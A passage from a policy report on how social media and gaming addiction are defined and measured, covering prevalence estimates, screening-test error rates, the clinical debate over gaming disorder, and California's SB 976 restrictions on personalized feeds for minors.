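| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 24 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Three of them have the same total, but the rules give conflicting results for two of the three. The person in the third row gave the lowest possible answer on conflict, the only item about damage, and still reached 24. A cutoff on the total lets strong feelings about social media make up for a lack of harm.

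The choice of rule has a large effect on prevalence. Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave the Bergen scale to adults in the United Kingdom and the United States in May 2020 and applied all four symptom-counting rules to the same answers (*Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*).

| Rule | UK sample (573 people) | US sample (474 people) |
|---|---|---|
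| All six at 4+ | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Four at 4+ | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| All six at 3+ | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Four at 3+ | 15% | 11% |

In the British sample, the strictest rule classifies 4 people as addicted and the loosest classifies 86. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (Cheng, Lau and colleagues, 2021) pooled 63 samples with 34,798 respondents and found the same pattern. Average prevalence was 5% in studies that required every criterion, 13% in those with a cutoff for severe cases or a strict count of symptoms, and 25% in those with a moderate cutoff or a looser count. Unlike the British and American comparison, this one is between different groups of people, so some of the spread may come from who took part. Estimates were also about twice as high in collectivist countries as in individualist ones (31% against 14%), but the scores alone can't show how much of that gap comes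 from behaviour and how much from the way people answer such questions.

Official recognition of gaming disorder has not produced consistent estimates of its prevalence. The WHO defined the disorder partly because doctors complained that they could not monitor it without a definition. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019) cites a review in which estimates ranged from 0.7% to 27.5%. Two of the more recent meta-analyses that Nagata and colleagues summarize put worldwide prevalence at 3.05% and 8.6%, and the lower figure falls to 1.96% when only studies with more rigorous sampling are included. A statute that refers to "the prevalence of addiction" among a service's users would therefore mean very little unless it also specified the questionnaire, the scoring rule and the sampling method.

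Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk recommend the loosest of their cutoff rules because it agreed with a statistical grouping of the respondents in 95% to 96% of cases. This agreement does not establish that the cutoff is right, since the grouping used the same six answers as the rule and no clinician examined the respondents. People over the cutoff were also four to six times as likely to score in the range for probable depression, which suggests that the scale does identify people who are unwell, but not that social media is what impairs them.

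Asking people directly whether they are addicted gives yet another estimate. Pontes and colleagues found that 14.4% of 3,222 Polish gamers agreed with the statement "I would consider myself addicted to video games", but only 0.96% (31 people) answered "very often" to at least five of nine questions modelled on the DSM-5 criteria. Instagram users also overestimate how addicted they are, according to research summarized by Nature Asia (2025), which suggests that news coverage calling frequent use an addiction may partly explain this.

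### Facebook's survey and its logs

A platform can do something that outside researchers rarely can, which is to compare what people say about their use with a record of it. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, did this as employees of Facebook. They surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and joined the answers to server logs from the four weeks before. They avoided the word "addiction" and counted a person's use as problematic if the person gave at least one answer from each of these lists:

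- **Negative impact:** Facebook hurts their relationships "very much"; they lose sleep over it "very often" or "always"; it hurts their work or school performance "greatly"; or its effect on their life is "very negative".
- **Control or preoccupation:** they have "very little or no control" over their time on Facebook, or they are "very" or "extremely" concerned about missing posts.

After weighting for age, gender and time spent, 3.1% of US users met this definition. Cheng, Burke and Davis required both parts because someone who stays up late on Facebook and feels in control may have chosen to. This is close to the definition of compulsive use, and better than a total score, because a person can't qualify through preoccupation alone, without harm. But someone who claims complete control and worries a great deal about missing posts still passes the second part. Cheng, Burke and Davis call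 3.1% an upper bound, which is fair compared with stricter definitions that require several kinds of harm. Looser definitions can yield several times as much, as the British and American figures above show.

Logged time on Facebook does little to distinguish people with problematic use from others. People with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on the site than people matched on age, gender, number of friends and account age, a gap of 0.28 standard deviations. If time on the site followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen person with problematic use would have spent more time there than a randomly chosen person without it in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Women spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use.

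People with problematic use also had a larger share of their sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. than other users, sent 62.7% more messages, and spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed. They were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the previous month, which looks like an attempt to regain control. Yet they rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other users did. So a regulator cannot identify harmful use by looking for people who think the service is worthless, and a rule that cut off people with problematic use would take away something they value.

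The results are correlations from Facebook alone in 2018, before short video dominated feeds, and they cannot show that anything in its design caused the problems. For example, people who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, but the breakup might have led to the problematic use or resulted from it.

Facebook later tried a broader measure. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), a set of notes on that internal research, explains that the researchers deliberately widened the definition to improve the service for more people than those with an acute condition, and that this necessarily produced a higher percentage. It also acknowledges that neither industry nor academics agree on how to measure problematic use. Meta had an interest in playing down a high number, but its complaint about the wording is reasonable, because asking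 how often people struggle to manage their time on Facebook presumes that they have some difficulty. A company that had to keep its score below a legal limit would have a strong incentive to prefer questions that presume people have no difficulty.

### How many of the flagged people are cases

*Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the DSM-5 criteria on social media. Psychiatrists at two hospitals in Nanchang, China, interviewed 81 patients aged 12 to 19 who had come in because of excessive internet use, along with their families. When a patient and a parent disagreed about hours, the psychiatrist checked the phone's screen-time record. All 81 patients met the ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder, adapted to social media, and this diagnosis was the standard for judging the DSM-5 criteria.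 The comparison groups were 81 pupils who used social media regularly without meeting the ICD-11 requirements and 81 who did not use it regularly.

The psychiatrists also assessed everyone on the DSM-5 criteria, counting anyone who met at least five of the nine as a case. These criteria flagged 79 of the 81 patients, 13 of the 81 regular users and none of the remaining 81 pupils. Their *sensitivity*, the share of true cases they caught, was therefore 79/81, or 97.5%. Their *specificity* is the share of non-cases they correctly cleared. Xie and colleagues report a specificity of 92%, but that pools the two comparison groups. Among the regular users alone, it was 68/81, or 84%, which is the better guide for a regulator because everyone on a social media service uses social media.

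Suppose the same criteria were applied to 10,000 regular users, of whom 3%, or 300, truly have the condition. The criteria would correctly flag 300 × 79/81, or about 293, of those 300. They would also flag 9,700 × 13/81, or about 1,557, people without the condition.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 293 | 1,557 | 1,850 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 8,143 | 8,150 |

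Only 16% of the flagged people are true cases, or about one in six. The test has not become any worse since it left the hospital, but the people taking it have changed. With p for the true prevalence,

share of flagged people who are cases = 0.975p / (0.975p + 0.160(1 − p))

The share of flagged people who have the disorder is 86% at a prevalence of 50%, 40% at 10%, and 16% at 3%. In the study, 79 of the 92 flagged people were patients, a high share partly because a third of all participants were patients.

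The estimate of 1,557 false positives is uncertain because it is based on only 13 of 81 people. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 10% to 26%, or roughly 930 to 2,480 false positives. The selection of participants adds to the uncertainty. Patients had to use social media or games for at least 40 hours a week, and they averaged almost 50 hours on social media, compared with 19 for the regular users. These groups are easier to tell apart than people in a real population, many of whom fall in between. Xie and colleagues also excluded everyone with another psychiatric disorder, such as depression, and depressed users might well report escape or preoccupation for reasons unrelated to compulsive use.

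Some of the 13 may have had a milder version of the problem. On a separate severity scale, the clinicians rated 11 of the 81 regular users as showing excessive use, 8 as mildly ill and 1 as moderately ill. Whether flagging such a person is a mistake depends on the consequence, since a leaflet about sleep would not harm them but a locked account might.

### What a law could do with a screening test

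If a statute required platforms to screen minors and restrict the accounts of those who scored over the cutoff, then at the error rates above, five out of six restrictions would fall on minors without the condition. Raising the cutoff would reduce that share but miss more true cases.

Setting a limit for the whole service runs into a different difficulty. Consider again the rule that caps at 2% the share of a service's users under 18 who may reach the cutoff. In the example 18.5% of users reach it, although the true figure is 3%. A service with no compulsive users at all would still record 16% and break the law. Statisticians can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate and rescaling:

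true prevalence = (measured share − 0.160) / (0.975 − 0.160)

For a measured prevalence of 18.5%, the formula gives a true prevalence of 3%. But if the false-positive rate is really 10%, the same measurement implies a true prevalence of about 10%, and a rate of 26% gives a negative number. A regulator would need a far larger validation study, in the country and age group concerned, before it could enforce a limit of 2%.

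Screening is much more useful for comparing groups. If both groups in a randomized test of autoplay answered the same questionnaire, false positives would inflate both results by nearly the same amount. The measured difference would be about 0.81 times the true difference, a modest and predictable loss. Random assignment also deals with publicity. In the Facebook study, people with problematic use were 2.1 times as likely to have seen posts about social media or phone addiction. A news story could therefore raise a service's score from one year to the next without any change in the product, but in an experiment it would reach both groups.

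For a decision about one person, a clinical interview can do better than a score. The psychiatrists in Nanchang could check a teenager's account of lost sleep or failing grades by asking a parent and looking at the phone. They could also require every element of the definition. Of the 81 regular users, 22 had lost some control over their use and 12 showed functional impairment, but none met all four ICD-11 requirements. The absence of such cases is not evidence of accuracy, because anyone who met all four would have been ineligible for the group. But the other counts show how many people a single criterion would include. An interviewer can also look for other explanations. Musetti and colleagues note that, under ICD-11, the clinician must rule out conditions such as a manic episode or substance use.

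The number of people flagged depends heavily on the definition as well as on the interview. The psychiatrists also applied the DSM-5 criteria by interview and still flagged 13 regular users, because those criteria let symptoms substitute for one another. A questionnaire with the same rule would probably flag more.

Interviews are slow, so it makes sense to screen everyone and interview only those over the cutoff. In the example, this takes 1,850 interviews instead of 10,000 but misses 7 true cases. The diagnosis may still change. In a gaming disorder study described by Musetti and colleagues, 60.4% of the people with a diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later, perhaps because many had started out as mild cases. A law that restricted someone's account based on a diagnosis would need to provide for a second interview.

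## Why clinicians have not settled the diagnosis

Even a careful interview assumes that there is a condition to find. Clinicians and researchers have argued since 2016 over whether compulsive gaming is a disorder in its own right, and most of their arguments apply equally to social media. If a drafter borrows a clinical definition, a company that wants to resist the rule can raise every one of these disputes.

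### The letter to the WHO and the replies

In November 2016, 26 researchers asked the World Health Organization to remove gaming disorder from the draft of ICD-11, in a letter published as *Scholars’ open debate paper* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that some people have serious problems because of the time they spend playing, but argued that no one had shown these problems were a new disorder. Few studies involved patients, and researchers did not agree on the symptoms. Aarseth and colleagues expected a formal diagnosis to produce many false positives among children and to lead researchers to stop asking whether the category was sound.

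Clinicians and researchers who had taken part in the WHO's meetings replied within months. In *Gaming disorder: Its delineation as an important condition for diagnosis, management, and prevention*, Saunders, Hao and colleagues (2017) described young patients who played for ten or more hours a day and had sleep deprivation, malnutrition and pressure sores. They cited research in which people with an online gaming addiction, identified by interview, had been unable to work or carry out normal activities on 7.5 days in the past year. The figure for depression in a separate study was 4.1 days. They answered the concern about stigma by pointing out that millions of people drink alcohol without trouble, and nobody treats this as a reason to ignore the harm it does to others. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address false positives, which depend on how well the criteria separate ill players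 from keen ones.

The critics responded with a longer paper by 37 authors, *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018). They argued that anyone proposing a diagnosis must first show that it is valid and useful, because schools, parents and governments will use it too. They wrote that when a patient plays intensively and is badly impaired, the playing may not have caused the impairment. They also denied that people need a diagnosis to get help, since families see family therapists without having a "family disorder".

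In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Rumpf and colleagues (2018) answered that the WHO decides on gaming disorder as it does on any other disease, from clinical evidence and public health needs. They added that the games industry would like to avoid responsibility, and that arguments from media psychology and games research may help it do so. The industry did lobby against the category, but Aarseth and colleagues had declared that they took no money from media companies. Saunders's group included a WHO employee and members of the ICD-11 working group, so a reader who discounts one side for its affiliations should discount the other too.

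The difference in professions probably matters more than any bias. According to Musetti and colleagues, most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported the diagnosis, while opposition came mainly from media psychology. Clinicians see people who already need help, some of whom may go untreated without a diagnosis. Media researchers who survey thousands of contented players worry about how many of them a criterion would mislabel, and regulators have to consider both the patients and the players.

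### Why games and not social media

Saunders and colleagues report that the WHO's original subject was "Excessive use of the Internet, computers, smartphones and similar electronic devices". Musetti and colleagues count 66 experts from 25 countries at a series of meetings that began in 2014. The participants decided to define disorders by what people do online rather than by the device, and nearly all agreed that games caused the greatest concern.

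Demand for treatment was a large part of the reason. A clinic in Hong Kong received 308 referrals for problematic internet use between October 2012 and January 2017. Of these, 63% mostly involved online gaming, and pornography and cybersex were the next most common problem. At the Kurihama centre in Japan, Humphreys reports, gaming was the main problem for 241 of 269 internet patients in 2019. The proportion was much lower at a Geneva clinic, where it was 43 of 110.

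Van Rooij and colleagues thought it arbitrary to single out games. They searched a psychology research database and found 229 articles on food addiction, 149 on video game addiction, 117 on sex addiction and 2 on dance addiction, and suggested that a general category of behavioural addiction might be easier to defend. A count of articles is a poor measure of need, but the criticism has some merit, because clinic numbers depend on who seeks help and which services exist. The gaming patients in Japan and Geneva were overwhelmingly male. In a meta-analysis that Musetti and colleagues describe, men were more likely than women to show disordered gaming and less likely to show social media addiction. A category based on who came to the clinics could therefore easily have missed a problem more common among girls.

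The manuals also handle uncertain cases differently. The American Psychiatric Association could list gaming in DSM-5 as a condition for further study, but ICD-11 has no provisional category, so the WHO had to either recognize a disorder or leave it out. Saunders and colleagues mentioned social networking only as something to examine as more information became available. A company therefore cannot cite the absence of social media from ICD-11 as a finding that its product is safe, and a legislature cannot treat the recognition of gaming disorder as evidence about social media feeds.

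### Criteria borrowed from drugs and gambling

A person who takes a drug regularly may need larger doses as the body adapts, and may become physically ill when they stop. Psychiatrists call these effects tolerance and withdrawal. When researchers apply these terms to games, tolerance means needing to play for longer, and withdrawal means irritability when play stops. Aarseth and colleagues objected that the resemblance is superficial. Someone may start playing for longer because friends have joined the game, and a teenager may be irritable because a parent has switched off the console.

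Saunders and colleagues replied that the WHO had not simply copied its description of gaming disorder from substance disorders, and that it had left out tolerance and withdrawal until researchers could establish whether they are coherent and common features of the disorder. This is a good reply to the complaint that the criteria came from substance disorders, but not to the complaint that they came from gambling disorder. Musetti and colleagues cite a review by Floros and Mylona that found the ICD-11 definitions of gambling disorder and gaming disorder essentially identical, with no clear justification for carrying the criteria over.

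Other psychiatrists see the common definition as an advance. Naomi Fineberg, in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, welcomes a framework that treats addiction as one process behind many harmful behaviours, with impaired control at its centre. Brain imaging gives this view some support. Saunders and colleagues review studies in which people with gaming disorder, like people with gambling disorder, were less sensitive to losses and reacted more strongly to cues. In these studies, the brain regions involved overlapped with those in drug addiction.

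Clinicians can't set a diagnostic threshold from such similarities, because the brain's reward system also responds to ordinary pleasures and its involvement is expected in anyone who loves a game. Dong and colleagues, cited by Musetti and colleagues, compared regular gamers with gamers who met the DSM-5 threshold and found that neither regional brain features nor communication between regions differed significantly. Courts and platforms can't currently use a brain scan to determine which fifteen-year-old has the disorder.

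### Separating patients from enthusiasts

Critics' most specific complaint was that preoccupation, tolerance and playing to escape a bad mood also describe enthusiasts, who think about their hobby all day, want more of it and turn to it when they feel low. Van Rooij and colleagues cite surveys in which these "highly engaged" gamers, who have symptoms but little impairment, make up between 1.1% and 10.9% of players. That range is similar to many estimates of the disorder, so confusing the two groups could easily double a prevalence figure.

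In a sample studied by Deleuze and colleagues, which Musetti and colleagues report, 77.3% of regular gamers met the criterion of preoccupation. Suppose that 3% of players have the disorder and that all of them are preoccupied. Among 10,000 players, 300 patients and about 7,500 others would then meet the criterion:

share of preoccupied players who are patients = 300 / (300 + 0.773 × 9,700) ≈ 3.8%

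Learning that someone is preoccupied would raise the chance that they have the disorder from 3% to only 3.8%.

Time spent playing does not separate the groups well either. Musetti and colleagues describe their earlier study, which sorted online gamers into four types. "Passionate" gamers played for more than four hours a day and had few psychological problems. "Preoccupied" gamers reported high anxiety and depression but did not play excessively. "Disordered" gamers played for more than six hours a day and had the worst functioning.

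*Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (Castro-Calvo et al., 2021) used the Delphi method, in which panel members rate statements separately, see how the others answered, and rate the statements again. Over three rounds, 29 international experts with clinical or research experience of gaming disorder judged whether each DSM-5 and ICD-11 criterion separates problematic from harmless gaming, whether it is useful in the clinic, and whether it predicts how the condition will develop.

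The panel agreed that several DSM-5 criteria are useful but voted against others. It rated tolerance and deception low, and judged that tolerance and escape cannot distinguish problematic gaming from ordinary gaming. It endorsed the ICD-11 requirements except for loss of interest in other activities, because the experts could not agree on whether that requirement is valid. Musetti and colleagues suggest that they disagreed because healthy people vary so much in their interest in other activities.

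The votes are evidence of professional opinion rather than of accuracy. The panel's members already worked on gaming disorder, so they could hardly have tested whether it exists. Still, they conceded much of the critics' case about false positives by rejecting particular symptoms rather than the whole diagnosis. In an editorial for a special issue on controversies in behavioural addiction, Casale, Müller and Brand (2025) say that researchers increasingly agree that impaired control is central and tolerance peripheral, but that most studies still use questionnaires that mix the two. The Bergen scale, for example, has an item on each and counts them equally.

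Legal limits on use can also make the criteria harder to apply. Musetti and colleagues point out that gamers whom the authorities lock out for long periods may be unable to show tolerance, because they cannot keep increasing their playing time, and may never find out whether they can stop on their own. A survey in a country that enforces such limits could record fewer cases even if nobody's underlying difficulty had changed.

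### A disorder, or a response to another one

Many people with compulsive use also have depression, anxiety or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Aarseth and colleagues argued that some of these people may play games to cope. If so, treating the gaming as the illness could make matters worse by leaving a condition such as depression untreated.

Saunders and colleagues answered that other disorders accompany every kind of addiction and that a doctor can diagnose both. Van Rooij and colleagues replied that they accepted this overlap but were asking whether the gaming is a reaction to the other disorder. They proposed testing this by treating the depression or social anxiety first and seeing whether the gaming problem goes away. If it usually did, a separate gaming diagnosis would add little.

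Surveys have not settled whether problematic gaming causes other mental health problems or results from them. Musetti and colleagues describe an analysis of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore in which Christopher Ferguson, one of the leading critics, and colleagues concluded that gaming symptoms are better understood as a consequence of mood disorders and ADHD. But in 2011 Douglas Gentile and colleagues had analysed what appears to be the same survey and concluded that depression and anxiety were among the *outcomes* of pathological gaming. If two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions about cause, the data probably can't support either. Van Rooij and colleagues complain that at least 19 publications have drawn on this Singapore dataset, often without saying so, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

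Studies that follow children over time give somewhat better evidence. Thorell, Burén and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms*, reviewed 28 reports and found that children with ADHD symptoms were more likely to develop heavy or problematic use, and that digital media use also predicted later symptoms. The links were more consistent for problematic use than for screen time.

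One of the reviewed studies, by Boer and colleagues, followed 543 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 15 for two years. After the researchers allowed for how inattentive the pupils were at the start, addiction-like use of social media still predicted later inattention (standardized coefficients of 0.31 to 0.51), but intensity of use did not. This supports a distinction between compulsive and heavy use. However, the pupils rated both their own media use and attention, so those who see themselves as lacking self-control may have rated themselves worse on both. The same person supplied both measures in 19 of the 28 reports reviewed.

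Adults in the Digital Addiction experiment cut their digital media use when paid to. Thorell and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they rule out randomized trials on the grounds that few people will agree to give up digital media. A similar trial with adolescents would need parental consent and have to run longer to detect changes in attention. But it could test whether less use improves their symptoms, which another survey could not.

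The two explanations are also compatible, because depression can come first and the feed can still make it worse. A lonely teenager who is already depressed may turn to a feed for comfort, sleep less because of it, and become more depressed.

### Turning everyday behaviour into illness

*Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (Billieux et al., 2015) argues that if researchers can show that gaming is an addiction by rewording the criteria for drugs, they can do the same for almost anything. The paper describes a routine in which researchers notice people doing a lot of an activity, assume that it is addictive, adapt a questionnaire from substance use, and look for risk factors already familiar from drug addiction. They usually find some, because impulsive or unhappy people overdo many things. No step in the routine could show that the activity is not addictive. The paper recommends studying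 the psychological processes that make a person lose control, instead of counting criteria.

Liam Satchell and colleagues satirized widely cited scales of social media addiction in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2021). They took items from those scales, replaced social media with spending time with friends in person, and gave the resulting questionnaire to 807 people. They classified 69% as addicted to their friends, using the same kind of rule as the social media studies, which requires a person to have only some of the symptoms.

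The questionnaire also passed the usual checks. People's scores were stable over four weeks and correlated plausibly with personality and risk-taking. A scale can therefore pass such checks without measuring an illness. Compulsive social media use may still be real, because a scale for heavy drinkers would also give silly results if someone replaced the word "alcohol" with "water". But the experiment suggests that a statute should not accept a questionnaire just because its publishers call it validated. Legislators should check whether anyone has compared its results with clinical interviews.

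Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues, including Billieux, tried to fix the problem with a stricter definition in 2017. In *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, they require repeated behaviour that causes significant harm or distress, impairs the person's functioning and persists over time. They then exclude four kinds of case:

- another disorder, such as depression, explains the behaviour better;
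- the person has willingly chosen a risky activity, as a professional athlete does;
- the person is intensely involved for a long period but is not significantly impaired or distressed;
- the behaviour is a way of coping.

The third exclusion protects enthusiasts and would be valuable in a law. The last, for coping, is much harder to accept, because doctors diagnose alcohol dependence in many people who drink to cope. In a statute, the exclusions for depression and coping would also give companies an easy defence, since they could argue that their most badly affected users were unhappy before they signed up. Treatment and liability may need different definitions, because a doctor has good reason to look for depression first, while a regulator may want to protect depressed users in particular.

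Calling ordinary habits addictions may do harm. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood report that, of 380 adult Instagram users in the United States, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted and 5% agreed strongly, but only 2% had enough symptoms to count as at risk. In a second study of 824 users, participants who were led to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more for overuse. The study measured feelings rather than later behaviour, and it included no children. Even so, it is a reason for caution about warning labels and about the state laws' use of the word "addictive", which most users will see without its legal definition.

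The dispute over everyday behaviour does not split researchers into two clear camps. Billieux, who wrote the best-known warning against overpathologizing, also joined Saunders and a WHO official in a 2017 commentary arguing that functional impairment should be central to diagnosing gaming disorder. A researcher can believe that the disorder is real and also that most people flagged by questionnaires do not have it.

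### Criteria proposed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to write criteria specifically for social media. According to Casale and colleagues, Moretta and Wegmann would start from the features that problematic social media use shares with recognized addictions such as gaming disorder. They would add two features that may be specific to social media, a preference for socializing online and a fear of missing out on what happens there. Fioravanti and colleagues, who examined 35 reviews of psychological risk factors for problematic social media use, also identify the preference for online contact as a distinctive feature.

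Both additions could bring back the enthusiast problem. A teenager with a stammer, or a gay teenager in a hostile town, may have good reasons to prefer talking online. The experiment with college students suggested that fear of missing out depends partly on what everyone else is doing, so it may describe a student's situation more than a disorder. These symptoms could help a clinician understand a patient who already meets the core requirements, but they should not replace impaired control or damage as requirements.

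It is also somewhat unclear what "social media use" refers to. Casale and colleagues distinguish people who want to belong from people who want others to see and admire them, and note that many studies treat them as one group. Products are merging too, with shopping inside social apps and gambling elements inside games. A diagnosis or statute defined by type of service may soon no longer describe anything specific.

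*Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that craving, an intense desire that the person does not want to have, is common to all addictions. Unlike ordinary desire, it persists when the person has not been deprived of anything, and it takes priority over other rewards. Psychiatrists added craving to the criteria for substance use disorders in 2013. Analyses of the eleven criteria have since found that craving is the least severe, so it may appear early, and that it best distinguishes people with more serious addictions from those with less serious ones.

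In some studies of behavioural addictions, which question people several times a day on their phones, a rise in craving was followed within hours by a higher probability of gambling or watching pornography. Seeing a cue, such as an image of a social network, can also induce craving. But neither manual yet includes craving among the criteria for behavioural addictions, and Allache and colleagues say that more data are needed to establish its role in the loss of control. They also admit that ordinary wanting uses largely the same brain circuits, so a survey would have to define "craving" carefully. People who say they "crave" a new episode usually mean that they are looking forward to it.

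Craving would appeal to a regulator because it is close to the idea behind considered preference, that people can be drawn to something they would rather leave alone. But a rule based on craving would also cover people who have strong cravings and resist them without much difficulty, so a law aimed at harm would still have to require impairment.

### What the disagreement is about

Neither side denies that some people are harmed. Aarseth and colleagues conceded this in their letter, and van Rooij and colleagues wanted more research on those people. Both sides also condemn the military-style camps that some countries use to "treat" young gamers. Where illness begins, how anyone could confirm that a boundary is right, and what causes what remain unsettled.

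Specialists have moved towards requiring both impaired control and impairment in daily life for a diagnosis, but they have said less about how much of each is enough.

Confirming a boundary is hard because there is no biological test to check it against. Depression has no such test either, but psychiatrists can support that diagnosis with long experience of how depression develops and responds to treatment. They have less evidence of this kind for gaming. In the gaming study in which most diagnoses had changed after a year, judgments about loss of control, the symptom specialists consider central, changed in 55.7% of cases. A meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues is more encouraging. According to Casale and colleagues, it found gaming disorder less stable than the major psychiatric disorders but about as stable as gambling disorder, which both manuals accept.

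The causal dispute is the most serious one for a legislature, and settling the diagnosis would not end it. The ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder all concern what the player does and suffers, not how the game works. Two teenagers can therefore receive the same diagnosis even if one plays a game full of paid random rewards and the other plays chess online. Sophia Achab, who runs the Geneva clinic, told Humphreys that she regards reward systems such as loot boxes as red flags. She considers the game alongside the patient's self-esteem and home life when she assesses risk, but the game's design is not part of the definition.

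A regulator usually needs to know how much compulsive use a product adds. Suppose two services each have 10,000 users under 18, and a regulator can find out how many use the service compulsively with autoplay on and how many would with it off.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive users with autoplay on | 300 | 200 |
| Compulsive users with autoplay off | 290 | 80 |
| Cases that autoplay adds | 10 | 120 |

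A regulator that counted diagnoses would focus on service A, which perhaps attracts more teenagers who are already unwell. But a ban on autoplay would prevent twelve times as many cases at service B as at service A. Some of the 120 may have been depressed beforehand, and depression may be why autoplay affected them so strongly, but they would still not be using the service compulsively without autoplay. To make this comparison, the regulator needs a consistent way to count cases, but it does not have to decide whether compulsive use is a separate disorder or a form of coping.

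Clinical research has produced little evidence of this kind. In the same special issue as Moretta and Wegmann's criteria, Flayelle and colleagues were still calling for studies of why, when and for whom particular game features weaken self-control.

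## Writing a rule that names design features or hours of use

Few experiments have tested particular features, but several legislatures have already restricted design features or children's hours of use without asking whether anyone's use is compulsive. California's SB 976 best shows the advantages and drawbacks of this approach, because companies have challenged almost every clause in court.

### What SB 976 forbids

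California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, signed in September 2024, bars companies from showing a minor an *addictive feed* unless a parent has given verified consent. A feed counts as addictive if it contains several items that users have made or shared, and if the service recommends, selects or prioritizes them "based, in whole or in part, on information provided by the user" or otherwise associated with the user or the user's device. This definition is not clinical, and it doesn't require proof that the feed has harmed anyone or that the company tuned it to keep people watching.

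The law therefore restricts what information about the user u a company may use in the ranking formula, score(u, i), but doesn't restrict the weights. A company could set the weight on viewing time to zero and still have an addictive feed. It could also rank items by predicted viewing time alone and comply, provided the predictions used no information about the person watching.

Some information is exempt. A feed is not addictive if the service relies only on the following, alone or in combination:

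- information that the service does not keep attached to the user or device, and that does not concern the user's earlier interactions with other people's posts;
- search terms that the service does not keep attached to the user or device;
- privacy and accessibility settings, technical facts about the device, and signals that the user is a minor;
- the user's express request for a particular item, or for a particular author's posts, as long as audio and video do not start by themselves;
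- the item's place as the next one in an existing sequence from the same source, again without autoplay.

Private messages, services where users interact only to buy and sell or to review products, and services where such a feed is not a significant part of the offering are also exempt.

Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it applies unless the company has reasonably determined that the user is an adult, under regulations that the California attorney general must adopt by that date. The attorney general's office published a draft on 15 May 2026 and was still reviewing public comments when it last updated its rulemaking page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026).

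Parental consent makes a feed lawful without changing it. Once a parent agrees, the company can rank the feed for any goal, including minutes watched. The exception leaves the judgment about harm to the parent, who may know how the child sleeps and does at school but cannot know what the software maximizes. There is some sense in this, because a regulator can find out what the software maximizes but does not know the child. However, a tired parent may tap "agree" without considering the harm.

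The law also bars services from sending notifications to minors without parental consent between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May. Services must give parents controls, some of them on by default, that hide like counts, make the child's account private, open the app on a feed that is not personalized, and cap the child's time on addictive feeds at one hour a day.

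### Three feeds under the definition

Suppose a 15-year-old in California opens each of these feeds and no parent has consented.

| Feed | Information it uses | Result under SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts ranked by how much each should improve this user's well-being | Past ratings and viewing, stored with the account | Forbidden |
| Newest posts first from accounts the user follows, with endless scrolling | The user's choice of accounts | Allowed, unless videos start by themselves |
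| Results of a search for "quadratic equations" | The search terms, discarded afterwards | Allowed |

The first feed resembles what Anwar and colleagues proposed, a recommender that maximizes enrichment. It needs data on what the user has watched and how they rated it, so it is legally an addictive feed even if it leads the user to stop watching and revise for an exam. The company could keep part of the idea by asking users at the start of each session what they would like to see and deleting the answer when the session ends. If it kept the answer for later sessions, the ban would apply again.

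The chronological feed stays lawful because the user requested the accounts in it. In a 2024 statement on the law, the California Attorney General confirmed that young people could still follow sources and see their posts in chronological order. The definition does not mention endless scrolling. It mentions autoplay only as a condition on some exemptions, so a feed of followed accounts loses its exemption when its videos play automatically.

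The search page loses its exemption if the service keeps the search terms and uses them to order the next day's feed, or if it reorders the results according to past viewing. The teenager would see the same page whether or not it was exempt, so an inspector would need access to the company's data flows.

A fourth feed might give every user the most-watched videos in the state, one after another, with autoplay and no end. SB 976 permits this feed because it uses no information about the individual. According to MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban On Recommendations*, Meta argued in its case against the law that the state's standards would push its feeds towards whatever is popular with the majority, at the expense of smaller communities. Meta has an obvious interest in the argument, but it is right that popularity is the easiest ranking signal left. Whether a popular feed is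 more or less compelling than a personalized one is an empirical question, but the definition permits the popular feed either way.

The law covers only feeds of items that users make or share, so it also leaves out platforms that supply their own content. One example is the drama platform that Bao studied, where paying viewers watched far more one-minute episodes than they had intended. Those viewers may need protection as much as TikTok users do.

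### What the courts have decided

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued before the law took effect. In December 2024 Edward Davila, a federal district judge in California, blocked some of its provisions. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the whole law for NetChoice's members while it heard the appeal, as Courthouse News reported. In September 2025 a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel ruled largely for California, in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson (Nelson (2025), *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*).

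The table shows the status of the main provisions after the two rulings. It is based on a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review* that has the same title as the opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

| Provision | Position after September 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
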